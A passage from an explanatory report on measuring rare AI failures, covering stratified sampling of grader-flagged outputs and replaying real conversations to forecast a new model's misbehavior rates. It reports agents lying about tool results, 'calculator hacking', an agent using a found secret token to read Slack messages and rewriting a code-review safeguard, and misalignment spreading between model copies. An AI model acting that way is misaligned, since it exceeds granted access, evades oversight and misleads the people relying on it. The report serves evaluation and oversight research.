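A developer can correct for both the grader's errors and the missing reviews by reviewing random samples of flagged and unflagged outputs. The flagged sample shows how many flags are false, and the unflagged sample shows how many failures the grader missed. The calculation is the same as for any stratified sample, with the grader's decision defining the strata. This avoids spectrum bias because the developer doesn't need to borrow sensitivity or specificity from another dataset.

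Reviewing samples of both flagged and unflagged outputs also takes far fewer human labels than reviewing a random sample of all outputs when the grader is good. With the earlier example grader and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the best method for random outputs needed about 930,000 labels for a standard error of 10% of the true rate. Reviewing about 10,000 flagged and 110,000 unflagged outputs would give the same standard error. But reviewers would expect to find only about one failure among the unflagged outputs, so the true rate could plausibly be further above the estimate than below it.

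Psychiatric surveys use the same design. *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity* describes an Australian survey in which researchers interviewed 1,825 randomly selected people who had screened positive for psychosis and 164 who had screened negative. *Autism spectrum disorder prevalence in Italy* describes a survey in which researchers selected 20% of children with intermediate questionnaire scores for clinical assessment and weighted them accordingly. An AI developer could similarly sample more heavily from outputs that fell just short of being flagged.

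Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, applied the idea to a language model that checked medical claims against heart disease guidelines. They audited all 606 claims the checker flagged and found 284 real errors. To look for missed errors, they sampled 300 accepted claims and rechecked them with a stronger model, which disagreed with the checker on 11. A doctor then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

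The doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 disputed claims and 2 of the 89 others. Pooling them gives an error rate of 5%, but the disputed claims were overrepresented. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

$$\frac{289}{300}\times\frac{2}{89}+\frac{11}{300}\times\frac{3}{11}\approx 3.2\%.$$

At that rate, all 14,274 accepted claims would contain about 452 missed errors, with a 95% interval of 95 to 963. The checker's sensitivity would then be about 39%, but could range from 23% to 75%.

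Claims that a second model disputed were wrong 12 times as often as the others, so a second model can help reviewers find missed failures. It doesn't have to be accurate, provided reviewers also check a random sample of the claims it accepts.

The same study shows that sensitivity can be misleading when it is calculated only from flagged cases. Masimov and colleagues ran the checker with four different search settings, which together caught all 59 distinct errors that the audit had confirmed. But the audit covered only claims that at least one setting had flagged, so the combined score had to be 100%, as they acknowledge. A developer that combines several graders and reviews only what they flag would also get 100%, no matter how many cases all the graders missed.

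### Too few missed failures to count

The corrections become unstable when reviewers find few failures among unflagged cases. In Cronin and Vickers's scan example, reducing the missed cancers from two to one raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also describe a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%. The heart scan study had 32 missed cases, so changing the number to 25 or 40 would have moved its 65% sensitivity by only about three points.

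Standard methods can understate this uncertainty. *Bootstrapping* estimates it by resampling the data, but if the data contain no missed failures, neither will the resamples. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive examination. The 95% bootstrap intervals for one overall measure of the test's accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time. For a small count of missed failures, an exact interval like the one for the million transcripts is safer.

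### Reviewers who miss what the grader misses

A random sample of unflagged cases helps only if reviewers can recognize the failures in it. Suppose the unflagged transcripts contain 1,000 subtly deceptive answers and reviewers notice half of them. A sample of 2,000 would still yield one recognized failure on average, and the developer would estimate the sensitivity at 29% when it was 17%. Even a larger sample would not reveal a kind of deception that reviewers never notice. Pavlou and colleagues note that a test looks more accurate than it is when its errors match those of the examination used to check it.

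Using a second model as the reviewer carries the same risk. In Masimov and colleagues' study, the stronger model repeated 113 of the checker's 235 outright mistakes on flagged claims. Models that raise the same false alarms may well also miss the same cases.

Some failures don't appear in the transcript. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs or regretted following the AI's advice. They consider their rates a likely lower bound, because people may never return to the conversation to report it. Reviewers would need other evidence, such as tool logs or later conversations.

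Reviewers' false alarms distort the estimate most in the unflagged sample, where each one would add about 500 failures that never happened. Zhang and colleagues report that a review of an ordering agent raised 147 suspected defects, and a second check designed to refute them confirmed only 85. Rechecking every failure found among unflagged cases takes little work because there are so few.

Reviewers should also apply the same standard to flagged and unflagged transcripts. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a bedside test for elbow fractures in which researchers planned to X-ray patients who tested positive and telephone the others about a week later. The phone calls could miss minor fractures. Some patients who tested negative had X-rays anyway, and a correction based on those X-rays showed that a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported. A developer would make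 the same mistake if experts investigated flagged transcripts while contractors skimmed the rest. Mixing the two groups and hiding the grader's verdict from reviewers helps prevent this.

Masimov and colleagues' sensitivity estimate has a similar weakness. They checked flagged claims against the guideline text but asked the doctor whether accepted claims were clinically correct, and these two checks may not measure quite the same thing.

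### Reviews prompted by complaints

User complaints can reveal missed failures, but using them to choose which unflagged transcripts to check violates the assumption behind Begg and Greenes's correction, because people complain when something seems wrong. Suppose users complain about 2,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts, and reviewers find 40 failures among those 2,000. Treating the 2,000 as a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would give an estimate of about 20,000 missed failures.

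Complaints can also make the rate look too low, since people rarely report a deception that worked. Dobi and colleagues found that the measured prevalence of rule-breaking content on Pinterest was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. They note that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. They did so less often than average when they had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. A review based on complaints would therefore find a larger share of the failures users regret than of those they never notice.

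The developer can still use the complaints by treating them as a separate stratum. Reviewers would check all 2,000 and count the 40 failures once each, then check a random sample of the 997,000 transcripts that had neither a flag nor a complaint.

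## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer can run the new model on a random sample of real conversations instead of correcting the results from an enriched set. Every eligible turn has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the deployment rate without weighting. Williams and colleagues call this *deployment simulation*. They compared its forecasts for three ChatGPT models with the rates they measured after release.

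### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws user turns uniformly at random from recent traffic with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that user message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
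4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions, and uses the share of flagged replies as the forecast for each category.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's real traffic, and the developer compares the two rates.

The forecast and the outcome both rely on the same graders, so any false flags tend to appear in both. A close match between the two therefore shows that the replay resembles real use, but the graders could still be wrong.

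The old model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation. Suppose a user asked it for an insult about a coworker and gave up when it refused. If the new model would have complied, the user might have asked for ten more, but the old traffic doesn't contain those requests. Simulating several turns could in principle supply them, but preliminary experiments didn't meaningfully improve the estimates, so Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply per conversation.

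The researchers tracked 20 categories: 11 kinds of harmful content and nine other behaviors, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation. The real traffic came to about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The researchers calculated the audit's detection limit for new behaviors in GPT-5.4's real traffic, assuming that the audit notices any behavior that occurs at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behavior with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 turns would occur 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times with a probability of 0.5%. With ten such behaviors, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The audit found none. The only success supporting the assumption of perfect detection is the audit's discovery that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator,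 or *calculator hacking*.

### Will a failure become more or less common?

Nine of the harmful-content categories also have scores on Challenging Prompts, so three releases give 27 comparisons of the two methods. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did in 7.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties. Every model scored 0% on its extremism prompts, so it predicted no change, while the real rate rose 18-fold in one case, fell 2.5-fold in another and rose 5.6-fold in the third. Counting a tie as a miss is reasonable, since a test that always gives zero can't detect a change. But the ties may reflect the number and choice of extremism prompts more than a weakness of hard sets in general. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and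 Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

The evidence for the simulation is weaker than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests. Only one method was right in five of the 13 cases, and each time it was the simulation. If the methods were equally good, the chance of all five favoring the simulation would be 1 in 32. Excluding ties leaves only two such cases, and the chance of both favoring it would be 1 in 4.

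Both methods failed on sexual content in GPT-5.2. The simulated rate fell from 56 to 38 per 100,000 turns, while the real rate rose from 53 to 89. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, both methods did little better than chance at predicting the direction of the change. The simulation was right 8 times and the hard set 9 times.

### Turning hard-set scores into rates

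To compare forecasts of the rates themselves, Williams and colleagues used the lines they had fitted to the hard-set scores and real rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Each category has its own line,

$$\ln q = \alpha \ln x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is a model's failure rate on the hard set and $q$ its rate in real use. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, they first added half a failure to every count, so 0 failures in 300 prompts became about 0.17%.

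The line has two unknowns and is fitted to only three points. Using the published rates, $\alpha$ is about 0.16 for hate, so doubling the hard-set failure rate raises the forecast by only 12%. For violent wrongdoing, $\alpha$ is about −0.6 because GPT-5.1 had the worst test score of the three older models but the lowest real rate, so doubling the hard-set failure rate lowers the forecast by a third. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was still within a factor of 1.5 of the outcome, but mainly because real rates of violent wrongdoing had stayed in a narrow range.

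The second, simpler baseline was to assume that each failure would be as common as it was with the previous model. The table shows failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 in 11 of the 20 categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Estimate from Challenging Prompts | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
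| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | – | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | – | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
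| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation did very well on violent wrongdoing and on lying about tools, where the real rate more than tripled. It did badly on calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. For harmful content, the forecast was too low in 8 of 11 categories. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

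### No clear win over assuming nothing changes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5-fold across all forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale.

Those figures are less impressive than they seem, because reusing GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of about 1.5-fold. Both sets of forecasts correlate highly with GPT-5.4's actual rates (roughly 0.87) because some failures, such as fabricated facts, are always far more common than others, such as extremism.

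The formal test gave the same result. Williams and colleagues had *preregistered* it, meaning they filed their hypotheses and scoring rule before looking at the outcomes. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The *p-value*, the chance of a result at least this favorable to the simulation if neither method were better, was 0.66.

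The scoring rule penalizes a forecast according to how surprising it makes the observed count. For rare failures, the simulation's extra penalty in a category is approximately

$$q\ln\frac{b}{p}+p-b,$$

where $q$ is the real rate, $p$ the simulation's forecast and $b$ the previous model's rate. For calculator hacking, in units of failures per 100,000 turns, this is $35.2\ln(11.0/1.7)+1.7-11.0$, or about 56. By the exact calculation, the simulation lost 57 points on calculator hacking and 100 on fabricated facts, and gained 97 on lying about tools. The other 17 categories together added only 5 points to its losses.

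So three categories, two of them very common, almost entirely determined the result of the test. Extremism changed the total by barely one point, although both forecasts were too low by a factor of at least 3.5. The category with the largest penalty, fabricated facts, also has some of the least reliable labels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that its judge for this category has lower precision. A different scoring rule could have given a different winner, but choosing one after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of preregistration.

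Williams and colleagues emphasize that the simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split partly follows from how they divided the categories. The error from assuming no change is the change itself, which is at least 1.5-fold in the first group and less than 1.5-fold in the second. A forecast that was always wrong by 1.4-fold would beat that method in every category in the first group and lose to it in many in the second. The developer also can't know before release which categories belong in which group.

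Large changes matter most for a release decision, though, and a forecast that assumes no change will always miss them. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become much more common.

### Three versions of the comparison

The win over Challenging Prompts has a complicated history. Williams and colleagues first filed forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error weakened the baseline forecast, which assumes no change from GPT-5.2.

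| Version | Categories won against previous rates | p-value | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Filed after improving the replay | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After correcting both mistakes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The last p-value comes from a *sign-flip test*. If neither method were better, each category's difference in score would be equally likely to favor either. Nine categories have 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of them favor the simulation at least as strongly as the observed result, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

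That is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Both corrections hurt the simulation, so there is no sign that the team went looking for a better result. But they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, and they say nobody should call the final result confirmatory. About 60% of the simulation's advantage comes from extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, the two categories in which GPT-5.4 scored 0% on the hard set. A hard set with more prompts in those categories might have closed much of the gap.

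The improved replay wasn't better in every category either. For harassment, it forecast 36.5 per 100,000 turns, which was further from the real rate of 63.4 than the 46.6 OpenAI had published in the GPT-5.4 system card.

### Separating replay errors from changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, for instance in how tools respond, or because people's conversations have changed since the developer collected them. After release, the developer can separate these causes by replaying the new model's own conversations with that same model.

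Let $r(5.4)$ be GPT-5.4's real failure rate, $r(5.4\to5.2)$ its rate when replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4\to5.4)$ its rate when replayed on its own. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{changed conversations}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{replay environment}}.$$

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the model's real rate is 40 per 100,000, but replaying its own conversations gives 20 and replaying old conversations gives 30. The replay environment halves the rate and the old conversations raise it by half, so the forecast of 30 is only 25% too low. If the developer fixed only the environment, the forecast would be 60, which is 50% too high.

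Williams and colleagues found that the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from what serves real users, and they have since changed this. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

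Changes in conversations over time still matter. The study's GPT-5.2 conversations end on January 31, 2026, and the GPT-5.4 measurements begin on March 12, so at least 40 days separate them. In the median category, the failure rate varied more from week to week with a single model than it changed from one model to the next, but the opposite was true for the categories with the biggest changes. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues used conversations from long periods to get broad coverage, but now think using only the most recent ones may be better.

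### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic. To test how well they could do without it, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to replay 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would fail less often. That is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but outsiders could use the same public conversations to compare models from different companies.

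The graders used the model's private reasoning to detect deception and similar behavior, but outsiders usually can't read it. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show how much access to the reasoning helps.

WildChat's users talked to much older ChatGPT models, so its conversations may predict failure rates better for OpenAI's models than for other developers' models. Williams and colleagues ask other companies to check this against their own traffic. WildChat also provides little evidence about agents, since it consists of ordinary chats.

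### Replaying work by coding agents

An agent's task is much harder to replay than a chat because it may involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, websites and company systems. Restoring all of these to their earlier state is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also actually run some commands in the copy. If the new model repeated a command from the original run, the second model could return the original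 result, including any failure. Reproducing failures is important because unexpected tool errors often lead to misbehavior.

Williams and colleagues measured realism by having a judge model try to pick the real run from a pair, and OpenAI later used a similar test for GPT-6 Astra. When the imitator had all the extra information, the judge wrongly picked the imitation 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% and close to the ideal 50%. OpenAI's figure of 42.6% for Astra came from a newer judge, so it doesn't necessarily mean the replay had become less realistic.

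Each of the 54,218 tasks in the Astra simulation involved at least one tool call and files that OpenAI could restore. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both ran every task, and the monitor flagged severe misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

In one flagged run, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live.

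With counts this small, the 95% interval for Astra's rate runs from 0.043% to 0.088% of tasks, and Sol's from 0.106% to 0.169%. For the ratio of the two rates, the standard error on a logarithmic scale is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{34}+\frac{1}{73}}\approx 0.21,$$

which gives a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.70 around the observed ratio of 0.47. This is where the earlier range of 30% to 70% for Astra's reduction comes from.

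This calculation treats the two sets of flags as independent, although both models ran the same tasks. If no task led to a flag for both models, the difference of 39 flags has a standard error of $\sqrt{107}$, or about 10, so it is 3.8 standard errors from zero. Any overlap would make the standard error smaller. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, but the interval doesn't account for errors by the monitor or the imitated tools. Not every kind of misbehavior became rarer, since Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

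OpenAI describes the result as a signal about its internal use of Astra. Its employees' coding tasks differ from those of outside customers, and the simulation covers only the tasks whose files OpenAI could restore.

### Forecasts after GPT-5.4

Later system cards contain new forecasts, but checking them has been difficult. In April 2026, the company forecast that 56 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 would violate OpenAI's harassment policy before any safeguards outside the model were applied. The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, says that OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates.

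The GPT-5.6 card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for Sol, about a sixth of the April forecast for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference between them on harassment. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in the measurement or the traffic. Forecasts from different system cards can't show a trend unless someone reruns the old model with the new method.

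OpenAI did check the replay by comparing GPT-5.5's real traffic with a replay of the same conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. To judge whether an error is larger than chance would produce, the card combines the number of failures in real traffic, $k_{\text{prod}}$, and in the simulation, $k_{\text{sim}}$:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\left(\frac{1}{k_{\text{prod}}}+\frac{1}{k_{\text{sim}}}\right)^{-1}.$$

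If the replay were perfect, the two rates would differ by a factor of less than $e^{1.645/\sqrt{k_{\text{eff}}}}$ about 90% of the time. With ten failures in each sample, that factor is 2.1, and with 100 in each it is 1.26. Most of the errors for harmful content were small enough to be due to chance, but several for misaligned behavior were too large. This check covers only the replay environment, because it doesn't involve a new model or new conversations.

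OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce 40% more sexual content violations than GPT-5.5, about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. It called a change significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't adjust for testing many categories. Among 20 categories with no real change, about two would still count as significant.

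The clearest later comparison with real use comes from coding agents. The simulation predicted that severe misbehavior would be more frequent with Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports similar-sized increases when its employees used Sol. This supports the forecast, though the forecast was easier to make because some of the replayed conversations came from employees' use of an earlier version of Sol.

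Developers can also try a new model on a small share of live users before a full release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that the share of unsafe replies in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% with the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% with the updated Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in live experiments. Live experiments show how users respond to the new model, which a replay can't do, but they expose real people to any failures.

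### Failures that old conversations cannot contain

Replaying more conversations doesn't help with uses that don't exist yet. When a developer gives a model a new tool, or the model becomes good enough for work that people never gave its predecessor, the old traffic contains no examples of that use. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from the GPT-5 series, where each model was fairly similar to the last, and aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

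A model's behavior can also change after release. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that a model with mostly harmless aims could develop dangerous ones in rare situations, such as very ambitious real-world tasks, and then pass them on to other copies of itself through shared code, memory files or the internet. Its example is xAI's Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research considers deliberate spread unlikely with current models, because they are still poor at long-term planning and at avoiding notice, but it expects the risk to grow.

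A replay runs each conversation separately, with a history that the old model helped to write. It would miss a failure that arises only after thousands of copies of the new model have worked in the same codebase for a month. Replaying the new model's own traffic every few weeks might catch some of these failures, but only after the behavior had begun to spread.

### Oversampling before the replay

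A random sample of old traffic is unlikely to include the conversations that would trigger very rare failures, even though the full traffic may contain them. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A developer would have to replay about a billion conversations to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10 million to within 10%.

Williams and colleagues propose the stratified oversampling described earlier as a remedy. Replay suits it well because the developer controls the sampling and can record each conversation's sampling probability.

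Suppose a developer has a billion conversations, and the new model would fail in 100 of them. A risk score that takes little compute puts 90 of those 100 in the riskiest 0.1% of traffic. The developer replays all one million high-risk conversations and finds about 90 failures, which is enough to study and to measure the high-risk group's contribution to the overall failure rate to within about 10%. It also replays a random million of the other 999 million conversations and almost certainly finds no failures.

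By the rule of three, the failure rate in the low-risk traffic could still be as high as 30 in 10 million. The developer would know only that the overall rate is between about 0.7 and 31 in 10 million. A uniform replay of 2 million conversations would probably have found no failures, giving an upper bound of 15 in 10 million and no lower bound. Oversampling makes the failures visible, but it uses half the replays on high-risk conversations, so the upper bound is about twice as high.

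The example also assumes that people check every flag. Without that check, a single false flag on a low-risk reply would count as 999 failures, about ten times the true total. A risk score built from older models' mistakes might also put far fewer than 90 of the new model's 100 failures in the high-risk group.
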